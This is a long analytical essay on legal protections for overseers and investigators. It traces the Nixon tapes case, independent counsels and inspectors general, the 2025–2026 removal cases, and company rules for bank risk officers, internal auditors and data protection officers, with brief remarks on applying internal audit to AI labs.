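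St. Clair's position was also weak because it left the person under suspicion in control of the evidence. A justice asked him about a president who takes money in return for appointing a judge. St. Clair said that even a conversation about such a deal would remain confidential and that the remedy was impeachment. The justice asked how Congress could impeach a president for something it could not find out about. St. Clair could only say that few things stay hidden forever. Time's *The United States v. Richard M. Nixon, President, et al* called his argument circular, because he also claimed that prosecutors could not charge a president until Congress had removed him and that Congress could impeach him only for crimes.

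### The Court's answer

Most of the points in the eventual ruling came up at the hearing, where the justices kept returning to what Nixon had already given up. One asked whether he had "dealt himself out of that argument" by creating a special prosecutor. St. Clair was also asked whether, under regulations with the force of law, Nixon had given up the power to dismiss Jaworski. He agreed that Nixon had, and added that nobody had dismissed Jaworski or was likely to. The justice replied that until someone did, there was a very real case to decide.

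All eight justices who took part agreed on the outcome; William Rehnquist did not participate. Burger dealt with the intra-branch argument before he reached privilege. He wrote that calling something an intra-branch dispute had never been enough to keep it out of the federal courts, and that judges have to look behind the names of the parties to see what they are fighting about. He cited the railroad case that Bator had used.

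Burger then traced Jaworski's authority to two laws and a published rule. Congress had given the Attorney General the power to conduct the government's criminal cases and to appoint subordinates to help. Under those statutes, the Attorney General had issued a regulation delegating this group of cases to the Special Prosecutor. St. Clair had argued that all prosecuting power came directly from the President, but the statutes and regulation gave the Court something more definite to apply than a general theory of the executive.

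The regulation also explicitly gave Jaworski the power at issue in the dispute, which was to contest a claim of executive privilege while seeking evidence. Burger cited Senate testimony by Bork, the regulation's author, to show that Bork had understood it this way. A vaguer charter that told Jaworski to investigate thoroughly and promised him full cooperation would have left much more room for St. Clair's claim that Nixon had kept this decision for himself.

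Burger then made the crucial point that "[s]o long as this regulation is extant it has the force of law." He relied mainly on *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 deportation case. The Attorney General had issued regulations that left certain decisions to a Board of Immigration Appeals and required the board to use its own judgment. The Court held that he could not make those decisions himself while the regulations stood, even though the power had originally been his and he could take it back by amending them. Burger accepted that the Attorney General could, in theory, amend or revoke Jaworski's regulation too, but he had not done so, and until he did, it bound the executive branch.

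In *Accardi*, the Attorney General could not tell the members of the immigration board how to decide a case, even though, as Albert and Simon point out, he could have dismissed any of them at will. So a subordinate's decision can legally bind a superior even if the subordinate has no removal protection.

Burger cited Jaworski's protection against dismissal, including the need for a consensus of congressional leaders, as a further reason why this was no ordinary delegation. It isn't clear how much the protection affected the result. He twice stressed how unusual the case was, and the justices might have been less willing to rule for a prosecutor whom Nixon could have fired that day.

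Finally, Burger had to show that the courts could decide this dispute, because the Constitution limits federal courts to real "cases" and "controversies". The special prosecutor wanted particular evidence for a pending criminal trial, and the president refused to produce it. Courts routinely rule on such disputes, and both sides clearly wanted to win, so the Court could hear the case even though they both worked in the executive branch.

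This part of the opinion also answers St. Clair's point that parties cannot create jurisdiction by agreement. The Court relied on the criminal case, which was already in a federal court, and on the regulation giving Jaworski the right to represent the government in it, not on Nixon's consent to being sued.

### The separate question of privilege

Once the Court had decided that Jaworski could demand the tapes, it still had to decide whether Nixon could withhold them. It agreed with Nixon that presidents need candid advice and that the Constitution gives their confidential conversations some protection, but it held that this protection is not absolute. Nixon had claimed a general interest in confidentiality, not that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets. The Court ruled that this general interest had to give way to a specific, demonstrated need for evidence in a criminal trial.

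The Court expressly left aside civil lawsuits, demands from Congress and state secrets. It also ordered the tapes sent first to Judge Sirica, who was to review them in private, pass on to Jaworski what was relevant and admissible, and return the rest under seal.

### How the demand came to bind Nixon

In one sense, the case did not refute the argument that a subordinate can only make requests of a superior. Jaworski never compelled Nixon to do anything. He asked a judge for a subpoena, and the judge issued it. St. Clair agreed with one justice that a judge had issued the subpoena, and he answered "Entirely" when the justice drily remarked that this made it "slightly judicial".

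This route depended on three conditions:

1. Someone with the power to do so had delegated authority to Jaworski, and the delegation covered both the investigation and the right to challenge a refusal in court.
2. The rule that contained the delegation was binding while it was in force, so Nixon and the Attorney General could not simply overrule him.
3. An enforcer outside the executive branch could decide the dispute and order Nixon to comply.

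St. Clair's United States attorney does not meet the second condition. He has authority to seek evidence and can go to the same courts, but he has to obey the Attorney General, who can tell him to withdraw the subpoena before any judge rules on it. The regulation governing Jaworski's office said that the Attorney General would not "countermand or interfere with" Jaworski's decisions. This clause helped him in court as much as the one about dismissal, though it gets much less attention.

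The outside enforcer mattered because Nixon had little power over it. Federal judges serve for life, and nobody can cut their pay. A superior can dismiss most investigators, reduce their budgets or narrow the scope of their cases, but a president could do none of this to Sirica. Nixon's side also could not complain that his own subordinate would be searching his private conversations, since a judge would sort through them instead.

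Because Jaworski went through a judge, he also had to show in advance that each tape was likely to contain relevant and admissible evidence, although he had not heard any of them. St. Clair argued that this was impossible and that the subpoena should therefore fail. Jaworski's counsel, Philip Lacovara, answered with a 49-page submission that drew on sworn testimony about the conversations. The Court found this sufficient, noting that participants had already described many of the recorded meetings under oath. For the other tapes, it inferred the likely subject from who had met, where and when. A subordinate who starts without logs or witnesses could therefore lose even with all three conditions in place.

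A court order also has to be obeyed, and judges can't enforce it themselves. Jaworski and Lacovara (1974), in *Brief for the United States*, dismissed the possibility that Nixon would defy the Court as speculation that should not affect its jurisdiction. That was a good legal answer, but it left open whether he would comply. At the hearing, St. Clair stopped short of promising that he would. He said that he was submitting the case for the Court's "guidance and judgment" on the law, and that the President had his own obligations under the Constitution.

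The threat of impeachment by Congress backed the Court's order. Time judged that defying the Court would almost certainly lead to Nixon's impeachment and conviction, and even his Vice President, Gerald Ford, said it would create "a whole new ball game". Nixon handed over the tapes and resigned on August 9, sixteen days after the ruling. Jaworski, who had taken him to court, stayed in office until October, according to his lecture *The Most Lustrous Branch* (Jaworski, 1977).

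### If Nixon had revoked the regulation first

Burger's opinion depends on the words "so long as", and he never explained what would have happened if the regulation had been revoked. The answer would probably depend on who revoked it and when.

If an Attorney General had validly revoked the regulation that gave Jaworski his authority before April 1974, Jaworski, like any other government lawyer, would have had no explicit power to contest privilege and no protection from being overruled. Nixon could have had the demand for the tapes withdrawn, and a court might have had no dispute to hear.

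But a valid revocation would not have been easy. The Attorney General held the power to issue and revoke the department's regulations, so Nixon needed the cooperation of William Saxbe, who held that office. Saxbe had told the Senate that he would not remove Jaworski except for gross impropriety. The clauses that required the congressional leaders' consensus and Jaworski's consent were also obstacles, and so was Gesell's ruling against the revocation of Cox's regulation. But Gesell was a trial judge, and the Supreme Court did not say whether it agreed with him. The Court also did not decide whether the limits on dismissal could bind a president who challenged them directly, because Nixon did not try to dismiss Jaworski.

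Albert and Simon thought that the subpoena might have survived if the regulation had been revoked after Sirica issued it. A replacement prosecutor might have refused to drop it, or Sirica might have been able to demand the tapes on his own authority, since federal judges can call witnesses themselves. In October 1973 Sirica had let his order for the first tapes stand after Cox's dismissal, and Nixon gave in before anyone could test whether it was still enforceable.

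The defendants had an interest in the tapes too. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 decision, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that could help it. If the government had withheld tapes that might clear a defendant, a judge might have dismissed the case.

Nixon's surest way to keep the tapes from the court would therefore have been to end the prosecution. Albert and Simon assumed that the government could defeat a judge's own subpoena by dropping the case, though they noted that some lawyers doubted this power was absolute. Without a trial, there would have been no need for the evidence, and the controversy on which the Court based its jurisdiction would have disappeared. But Nixon would have had to find someone to drop the case against his own former aides while the House was considering whether to impeach him. The House had also subpoenaed about 145 tapes, and St. Clair told the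 justices that Nixon had complied with only the first of its subpoenas.

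## Independent counsels and inspectors general: protection written into law after Watergate

An Attorney General could in principle have revoked the regulation that protected Jaworski, but only Congress can repeal a statute. In October 1978 President Carter signed two laws that gave investigators inside the executive branch statutory protections. The Ethics in Government Act provided for a prosecutor, later called an independent counsel, to handle cases against high officials, and made that prosecutor very hard to fire. The Inspector General Act placed a permanent inspector general in each of twelve departments and agencies. A president could fire an inspector general for any reason, but the inspector general had a legal right to see the agency's records.

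### A prosecutor chosen by judges

The independent counsel law took the choice of prosecutor away from the executive. In its 1988 version, which the Supreme Court described in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), an appointment went through four steps:

1. The Attorney General received information that a senior official, such as the President or a cabinet member, might have committed a federal crime.
2. The Attorney General had up to 90 days to look into it, without using subpoenas, grand juries or offers of immunity.
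3. Unless there were "no reasonable grounds" to investigate further, the Attorney General had to ask a special court for an independent counsel.
4. The court, three judges whom the Chief Justice had picked for two-year terms, chose the counsel and defined the scope of the case.

Within that scope the counsel had nearly all the powers of the Attorney General, including the power to contest claims of privilege in court, which had mattered most in the tapes case. The Justice Department had to suspend its own work on the matter, lend staff if the counsel asked, and pay all the costs.

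Congress took the 1978 law's ground for dismissal, "extraordinary impropriety", almost word for word from Cox's charter, then loosened it to "good cause" in 1982. Only the Attorney General, acting personally, could dismiss the counsel, and then had to explain the decision to the special court and the Judiciary Committees of both houses. The counsel could also sue, and a court could order reinstatement, a remedy that had not been tested in *Nader v. Bork*.

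### *Morrison v. Olson*

The case that tested the law began, like Cox's, when a president refused to hand over documents. In 1982 two House subcommittees subpoenaed files from the Environmental Protection Agency, and President Reagan ordered the agency to withhold some of them. Theodore Olson, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had advised him. The House Judiciary Committee spent two and a half years investigating the department's part in the dispute, and its 3,000-page report suggested that Olson had given false testimony to Congress.

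The special court appointed Alexia Morrison to investigate Olson. He refused to comply with her grand jury's subpoenas, arguing that the law behind her appointment was unconstitutional, and an appeals court agreed. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Archibald Cox signed a brief from the campaign group Common Cause supporting Morrison.

The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to one. William Rehnquist, who had recused himself from the tapes case and was now Chief Justice, wrote the opinion. He first held that judges could appoint the independent counsel. The Constitution lets Congress give courts the power to appoint "inferior" officers, and Rehnquist held that Morrison was one because a higher official could remove her, she had a single task, and her office would close when she finished it.

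The limit on dismissal was harder to justify. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, on the theory that they did not exercise executive power. Prosecutors clearly do, so Rehnquist asked instead whether the limit stopped the President from doing his constitutional duty. He concluded that it did not, because the Attorney General could still dismiss Morrison for misconduct and no counsel could take office unless the Attorney General asked for one.

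Rehnquist also stressed that Congress had given itself no role in the dismissal. In that respect, Morrison's protection was legally sounder than Jaworski's, which had depended on a consensus of congressional leaders.

### The accountability objection

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone. He read the Constitution as giving the President all of the executive power, which plainly includes prosecution. The majority's admission that the law reduced the President's control was therefore enough for him to find it unconstitutional. The majority had counted the power to dismiss for good cause as a form of control. Scalia compared this to calling shackles a means of locomotion, because the good-cause requirement limited the President's control.

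Scalia also made a practical objection that does not depend on the Constitution. An ordinary prosecutor has many possible cases and a limited budget, and must decide whether pursuing one suspect is worth the time it takes from other cases. An independent counsel had one suspect and could hire as many people as she "deems necessary", and the Justice Department paid her costs. Scalia calculated that four independent counsels had spent almost $5 million in sixteen months, about a tenth of what the department's whole Criminal Division received in a year. The law required regular reports on spending but set no limit.

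He worried about the staff too. Lawyers would have to leave their careers for a temporary job investigating one named person, and those who volunteered might not be neutral. If the investigation turned vindictive, voters would have nobody to punish, because the judges who had chosen the counsel held office for life and the President could truthfully say that he had no control over the matter.

The executive branch had made the same complaint in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Appellees*, which called each independent counsel a politically unaccountable "mini-Executive Branch". The department accepted that a president has a conflict of interest when people close to him are under suspicion. But it argued that the Constitution builds this conflict into the office and leaves Congress and the voters to punish a president who handles it badly. If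 Congress wanted an outsider, the department said, it could create a special prosecutor nominated by the President, confirmed by the Senate and still accountable to the President.

But that prosecutor would have been in roughly Cox's position on October 20, 1973, without even Cox's charter. The political remedy is also weak because Congress and voters can punish only what they find out about, a problem the justices exposed when they questioned Nixon's lawyer. Scalia's answer, a fair one, was that political pressure had produced special prosecutors in the 1920s and again in Watergate, before any statute required one. This fits the view that politics did more than the regulation to restore Cox's office. Still, the pressure worked in 1973 partly because senators could hold up Richardson's confirmation, and a president with a compliant Senate would not have faced that.

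### The law's end and the rules that replaced it

Scalia feared that the law would be permanent. He wrote that a Congress hostile to the president would have no reason to repeal it and a friendly one would not dare. He was wrong, mainly because the law expired every five years unless Congress renewed it, so it could end without a vote for repeal.

By the 1990s both parties had reasons to let the independent counsel law lapse. Republicans resented Lawrence Walsh, who had spent more than six years investigating the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Democrats resented Kenneth Starr, whom the judges had appointed in 1994 to investigate a property venture in which President Clinton and his wife had invested. In 1998 Starr sent the House a report on Clinton's affair with a White House intern, Monica Lewinsky, and his false statements about it, and the House impeached Clinton.

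Starr's investigation is the usual example of Scalia's single-target prosecutor, and it fits, though Starr could not widen his own scope. Janet Reno, Clinton's Attorney General, asked the judges to add the Lewinsky matter, and they agreed. The formal check on scope worked as Congress had designed it but did little to contain the investigation. In 1999 Reno and Starr both told the Senate that it should not renew the law, which expired on June 30.

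New Justice Department regulations took effect the next day. They have the Attorney General appoint a special counsel from outside the government, define the case, approve the budget and decide each year whether the work should continue. Only the Attorney General can dismiss the special counsel, and must do so personally and give the reasons in writing. The permitted grounds are misconduct, dereliction of duty, incapacity, conflict of interest and "other good cause", which includes breaking department policy.

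The 1999 rules meet much of Scalia's objection, because an official who answers to the President is responsible for the special counsel. But they protect the investigation much less than Jaworski's charter did. Jaworski's Attorney General had promised not to overrule him. Under the 1999 rules, the Attorney General may block any step that seems to depart too far from the department's normal practice, and does not have to tell Congress until the investigation ends. The Attorney General could therefore stop a special counsel from subpoenaing a president before a judge had considered the subpoena.

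By their own terms, the rules also create no rights enforceable in court, so a dismissed special counsel could find it hard to bring the kind of case that succeeded in *Nader v. Bork*. Even the power to appoint special counsels is in some doubt. In July 2024 a federal trial judge, Aileen Cannon, held that no statute had authorised the appointment of Jack Smith, the special counsel who was prosecuting Donald Trump. She treated the Supreme Court's contrary statement in the tapes case as a side remark that did not bind her. The government dropped its appeal against Trump after he won that year's election, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

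### The inspector general's mix of powers

An inspector general resembles a company's safety officer or internal auditor more closely than an independent counsel does. The job is permanent, covers one agency, and consists mostly of auditing programmes and investigating fraud or waste. It seldom involves anyone powerful. Inspectors general cannot prosecute and must report suspected crimes to the Attorney General.

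The Act places each inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency's head, but the head may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The exceptions are a few departments, including Justice and Defense, where the head can halt work that involves certain secrets but must then explain the decision to Congress.

To get evidence, inspectors general have two separate tools:

- Inside the agency, they have an access right. The Act entitles them to all records available to the agency that relate to its programmes and operations.
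- Outside it, they have subpoenas. They can demand documents from contractors, grant recipients and others, and a federal court can enforce the demand.

The clause that gives inspectors general subpoena power requires them to use "procedures other than subpoenas" to get information from federal agencies. Most of them also cannot compel anyone to testify. An inspector general therefore has more legal power over a company that sells paper to the agency than over an official in the next office. If agency staff unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector general must report this to the agency's head under the Act. This can help when a subordinate is being stubborn, but not when the head ordered the refusal.

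The remaining pressure comes from Congress. Each inspector general writes a report twice a year, and the agency's head must send it to Congress within 30 days, along with any comments. When an inspector general reports "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the deadline is seven days.

The table sets the three designs against the levers that a superior normally holds.

| Lever | Independent counsel (to 1999) | Special counsel (since 1999) | Inspector general |
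|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Three judges | Attorney General | President with the Senate's consent, or the agency's head in many smaller bodies |
| Dismissal | Attorney General, for good cause, with review by a court | Attorney General, for good cause, which includes breaking department policy | For presidential appointees, the President, for any reason, after giving Congress 30 days' notice |
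| Budget | Justice Department paid all costs, with no ceiling | Attorney General approves it | Congress funds the larger offices through separate accounts |
| Scope | Judges defined it | Attorney General defines it | Anything in the agency's programmes and operations |
| Access to records | Grand jury subpoenas, and a right to contest privilege in court | The powers of an ordinary federal prosecutor | Right to the agency's records, and subpoenas for outsiders' documents |
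| Existence of the post | Lasted until the counsel or the judges found the work complete | Attorney General decides each year | Permanent unless Congress changes the law |

### The fight over "all records"

The Act's right of access to "all records" looked absolute. Congress extended the Act to the Justice Department in 1988, and for about two decades the department's inspector general mostly got what the office asked for. In 2010 the FBI, part of the department, began withholding some files. Its lawyers argued that other statutes restricting access to grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and credit reports overrode that right.

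The department's leaders responded by granting permission case by case. The inspector general usually got the files, but often late, and only because the officials the office was supposed to oversee had agreed. Other watchdogs had similar trouble. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general signed a letter to Congress complaining about restrictions at the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and a board that investigates chemical accidents.

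Inspectors general cannot subpoena federal agencies, so a judge had no subpoena to enforce. The question went instead to the Office of Legal Counsel, Olson's old office, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. Like the FBI, it is part of the Justice Department, the department the inspector general was responsible for investigating. In July 2015 the office largely sided with the FBI, concluding that the inspector general could see the restricted material for many purposes but not all.

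Congress reversed this in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. The right of access now applies despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that names inspectors general and expressly limits what they may see. Congress left out a provision from earlier drafts that would have let them compel testimony from some witnesses outside the government.

The dispute lasted six years, although the statute gave the inspector general access to "all" records. A right of access is much weaker than it appears if only the agency's own lawyers can interpret it. The inspectors general could appeal to Congress, which eventually acted, but an investigation that depends on one set of files usually can't wait for Congress to pass a law.

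### The dismissals of January 2025

The Act has always given inspectors general little protection against dismissal, because it has never limited the President's reasons for removing them. The 1978 version only required him to tell Congress what his reasons were. In 2008 Congress added that he must do so 30 days in advance. In 2022, after President Trump had removed several inspectors general in his first term with little explanation, Congress also required the notice to contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

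On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed many inspectors general at once. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Case*, puts the number at "over a dozen". The title of a commentary by the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, puts it at 17.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on February 12. According to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025), the administration replied that the law did not oblige the President to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before dismissing them. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the administration in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), arguing that dismissal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" under the Constitution and that none of the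 narrow exceptions applied.

On September 24, Judge Ana Reyes declined to order the government to reinstate the eight inspectors general, whom the President had fired without warning or rationale. She thought it "obvious" that he had broken the law, Law360 reported. But a court grants such an order only to prevent irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that being unable to work for 30 days does not qualify.

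The statute regulates only the procedure for dismissing inspectors general, and it requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice. If Judge Reyes had reinstated the eight, the President could have sent proper notice the same day and lawfully dismissed them a month later. The rule therefore guaranteed them at most another month in office, and a court was unlikely to treat the loss of that month as irreparable.

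One objection to her reasoning is that the notice period also exists for Congress, which gets a month to ask questions while the inspector general is still in office and has the files. An inspector general dismissed overnight cannot finish a report or warn a committee. But that loss falls mostly on Congress and the public, who were not the plaintiffs.

In both the inspectors general's case and *Nader v. Bork*, a judge declared the dismissals illegal within a year, but nobody was reinstated, though Cox had not asked to be. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the inspectors general's case as ongoing in August 2026.

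### *Trump v. Slaughter*

By then the Supreme Court had changed the law that any stronger protection would depend on. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By statute, he could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld that wording in the same statute.

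On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts based the opinion on accountability. He reasoned that officials who enforce the law use the President's power, not their own, so voters can fairly judge a president for how they use it only if he can remove them. If he can't, he and the officials can blame each other. Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the President, and from him to the public.

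Roberts also denied that protection from removal takes an agency out of politics, because an agency that need not fear the President tends to defer to Congress, which controls its money and powers. He rejected Slaughter's suggestion that courts should accept any reasonable limit on dismissal. He thought that test would let Congress take most government departments out of the President's control.

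Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution's text does not mention a power to remove officials. Congress had created commissions with this kind of protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted it. In her view, some decisions should depend on expertise and law, not only on who is in favour with the White House.

She also cited a remark from *Humphrey's Executor* that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure cannot be relied on to stay independent of that person. Scalia had quoted the same remark in 1988 to show that a good-cause rule takes control away from a president. The two sides largely agree about what removal protection does, but disagree about whether an elected president should have to accept it.

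The majority's argument is strongest for an agency like the Federal Trade Commission, which makes rules for businesses and sues them, because voters can see those decisions and blame someone for them. It is weaker for an official who investigates whether the President's own circle has done something wrong, because firing that official can keep voters from learning what they need to know to assign blame. Roberts himself cited Alexander Hamilton on the public's need to discover the misconduct of those it trusts. Slaughter was not investigating Trump, so the justices did not have to address this problem.

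The tapes ruling still stands, and Roberts listed it among the cases showing that a president is not all-powerful. A president may now be freer to dismiss an investigator, but he still has no right to ignore a court's order for evidence.

### *Trump v. Cook*

On the same day, the Court reached the opposite result in a case about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In August 2025 Trump had written to Lisa Cook, one of its governors, accusing her of making false statements on mortgage agreements and declaring her removed. The law allows a president to dismiss a governor only "for cause". A trial judge ordered that Cook could stay in office while she fought the case, and the administration asked the justices to lift the order.

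The justices refused by five votes to four. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority held that before dismissing a governor, the President must at least explain the evidence, offer some way to respond, and set a deadline for the response. It also held that cause must imply that the person is unfit for the post, so a wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough, and that the courts may review a dismissal and keep the official in place in the meantime. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes the majority's view that the government's reading would have turned the protection into "at-will employment".

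The majority also held that protecting the governors is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). It distinguished Slaughter's case on historical grounds, seeing the Federal Reserve as the successor to the first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which also operated outside the President's full control. Sotomayor joined the ruling for Cook but, in her *Slaughter* dissent, asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. Neither opinion seems to give a satisfying answer. If the founders thought some work goes better without political interference, a central bank seems unlikely to be the only example.

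Cook's protection is incomplete. The Court said that it "need not fully demarcate the contours" of cause, as Semafor noted, so Trump could give her a proper hearing and try again to fire her. She still did far better than the inspectors general, because her statute limited the reasons for dismissal. A president without a good reason could not remove her just by waiting a month.

### Officials further down

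*Slaughter* concerned the head of an agency. Most government investigators rank lower, as inferior officers or ordinary civil servants, and the Court did not say whether they can still be protected from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that before the ruling the Court recognised two exceptions to a president's power to dismiss officials. One, now gone, covered expert commissions like Slaughter's. The other, which comes mainly from *Morrison v. Olson*, covers inferior officers with limited duties and no power to make policy.

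Sotomayor doubted that the second exception is safe, because lower officials also wield some executive power and protecting them would break Madison's chain too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that his argument also applied to them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

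Scalia's 1988 dissent in *Morrison* contains a reason to stop short of that. In a footnote, he accepted that the law may protect inferior officers from dismissal without cause, because they work under superiors whom the President can fire. But he added that good cause must include refusing to accept supervision. Such protection would shield a subordinate from a boss's whims, but it would be of little help if the boss ordered the inquiry to stop.

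A test case was already under way over the administration's dismissal of two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch. In March 2026 the board that hears federal workers' appeals accepted that the Attorney General can fire such inferior officers without restriction. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reported in June that all the judges of a federal appeals court would reconsider the question together.

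The inspectors general's protection is similarly uncertain. Reyes did not need to decide whether the 30-day rule is constitutional, and after *Slaughter* the government has a better argument that it isn't. The rule might survive because it only delays a dismissal rather than forbidding it. If courts strike it down, Congress will have to rely on other tools. The Congressional Research Service mentions taking powers back from agencies and refusing to confirm nominees. The Senate used its confirmation power to press Richardson in 1973.

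*Slaughter* rests on a clause of the Constitution that gives the executive power of the United States to one elected person, the president. No such clause applies to a company's chief executive, so the ruling does not restrict what a private company may promise its officers. Within ordinary company and employment law, a board can still agree to dismiss a safety officer only for listed reasons, and only after giving the officer the kind of explanation and chance to respond that Cook won.

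## Protected overseers in private companies: bank risk officers, auditors and data protection officers

Some companies already have rules like this, usually because a law or a regulator requires them. A large bank normally needs its directors' approval to dismiss its head of risk or its chief auditor. European Union law instead restricts the reasons for dismissing a data protection officer, who checks how an employer handles personal information. The employer may not dismiss the officer for doing that job.

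### Who may dismiss a bank's head of risk

A bank's head of risk, often called the chief risk officer, runs the department that estimates how much the bank could lose and challenges the lenders and traders who take those risks. The job belongs to the second line of the Three Lines Model, like a lab safety officer's, and has the same weakness, because the head of risk may have to object to profitable business that the chief executive wants.

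Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive bars a bank from removing its head of risk without prior approval from "the management body in its supervisory function", and requires that the head of risk have direct access to that body. In Germany and other countries where companies have two boards, this means a supervisory board with no executives on it. British banks have a single board, and the *Risk Committee* chapter of the rules set by their supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, requires only that "the management body" approve the removal. A British chief executive usually sits on that board and could take part in the decision unless the other directors prevented it.

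The EBA, the EU's banking authority, describes the risk department's communication with the supervisory board as independent of senior management, so the department can raise concerns and give warnings without asking the chief executive first. The EBA's guidelines also give the department access to every part of the bank that could create risk. Amendments to the directive in 2024, which member states had to apply from January 2026, extended the same article to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

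The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, applies heightened standards to those with at least $50 billion in assets (OCC, 2023). These standards restrict more of the ways a superior could put pressure on an overseer than the European rule does. The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment or removal of the head of risk, and must approve the officer's pay each year. The audit committee has the same powers over the chief auditor. Both officers rank one level below the chief executive, and nobody who runs a money-making part of the bank may supervise them. The head of risk has unrestricted access to the board, and the chief auditor has unrestricted access to the audit committee.

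The OCC's standards also require a bank's risk department to tell both the chief executive and the board when a business unit breaks the bank's risk rules. If the chief executive breaks the rules, or fails to hold business units to them, the department must tell the board or its risk committee. It must do the same when its view of a major risk differs from the chief executive's. An officer who reports the chief executive is therefore carrying out a written duty, which makes it harder to treat the report as disloyalty.

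Neither the European nor the American rule limits the reasons for dismissal. If the directors side with the chief executive, they can remove the head of risk on any ground that ordinary employment law allows. Cox's charter, by contrast, let the Attorney General dismiss him without anyone else's approval, but only for extraordinary improprieties. The bank rules probably protect better against a chief executive acting alone, because the chief executive lacks the power to dismiss and nobody has to decide what counts as an impropriety. They give very little protection if the board is loyal to the chief executive or if the evidence points to the directors themselves.

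### Auditors, and the money to investigate

Chief auditors in other industries mostly rely on their profession's own rules, the international standards written by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In the 2017 edition, the IIA (2016) said that an audit function is independent when its head reports to the board on matters of substance. For example, the board approves the audit budget and the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay. The current edition, which took effect in January 2025, keeps this principle. Under it, the board "establishes and protects" the audit function's independence (quoted in Wisconsin Department of Employee Trust Funds, 2024).

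Auditors usually get better access to records than risk officers do. Under the profession's standards, the audit function's charter should give it access to the records, people and property its work requires. The EBA's guidelines for banks specify that this access should include the minutes of all committees and decision-making bodies. An auditor with that access could compare what a chief executive had told the directors about a risk with what the staff had reported.

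But the standards bind a company only if it adopts them. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) advises chief auditors to explain the conditions for their independence to the board and senior management, and to find out whether both accept them. It also covers what to do if they don't. If the auditor meets the two groups separately, the guide recommends seeing senior management first. This may be good diplomacy, but an auditor may then have to ask the people under audit to agree to the conditions. Schuett and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) propose bringing internal audit to AI labs, where no bank regulator would insist on those conditions.

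A regulator can make the same conditions mandatory. US federal regulations (eCFR) require the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other American lenders, to have an audit committee charter that lets them remove the internal auditor only with the committee's approval. The regulations also give the auditor unrestricted access to the committee.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Under the Act, the audit committee of a company listed on an American stock exchange must consist of independent directors. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor and can hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay them whatever the committee considers appropriate, so a chief executive cannot stop an inquiry by refusing to fund it. The Act also makes it illegal for executives to coerce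 or mislead the outside auditor in order to falsify the accounts.

These powers belong to the committee, and staff can benefit from them only by persuading it to act. The Act requires a confidential channel for employees to send complaints to the committee, but only complaints about accounting and auditing. A listed AI lab would have to pay for lawyers the committee hired to examine its accounts. A safety officer who suspected the chief executive of hiding a dangerous test result would have no budget under the Act, and might first have to convince the committee that the matter fell within its remit.

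### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, applies to far more companies than the banking rules. Since 2018 it has required a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive information on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it obeys the law, and is the contact for the government's data protection authority.

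Under Article 38(3), nobody may instruct the officer how to do the job, the employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Article 38 also entitles the officer to the necessary resources and to access to personal data and the operations that use it. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

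The ban on penalties is useful because it covers more than dismissal. A company that froze an officer's pay in retaliation for an awkward report would break the rule. But the protection depends on the employer's motive. The company can still dismiss the officer for an unrelated reason, such as a reorganisation, and the two sides may then dispute whether that reason was genuine.

German law removes much of that argument. A company that has to appoint a data protection officer can remove them from the post only for a reason serious enough to justify ending a contract without notice. The same standard applies to ending the officer's employment, both during their time in the post and for a year afterwards. Without that extra year, a company could move an inconvenient officer to another job and dismiss them a month later.

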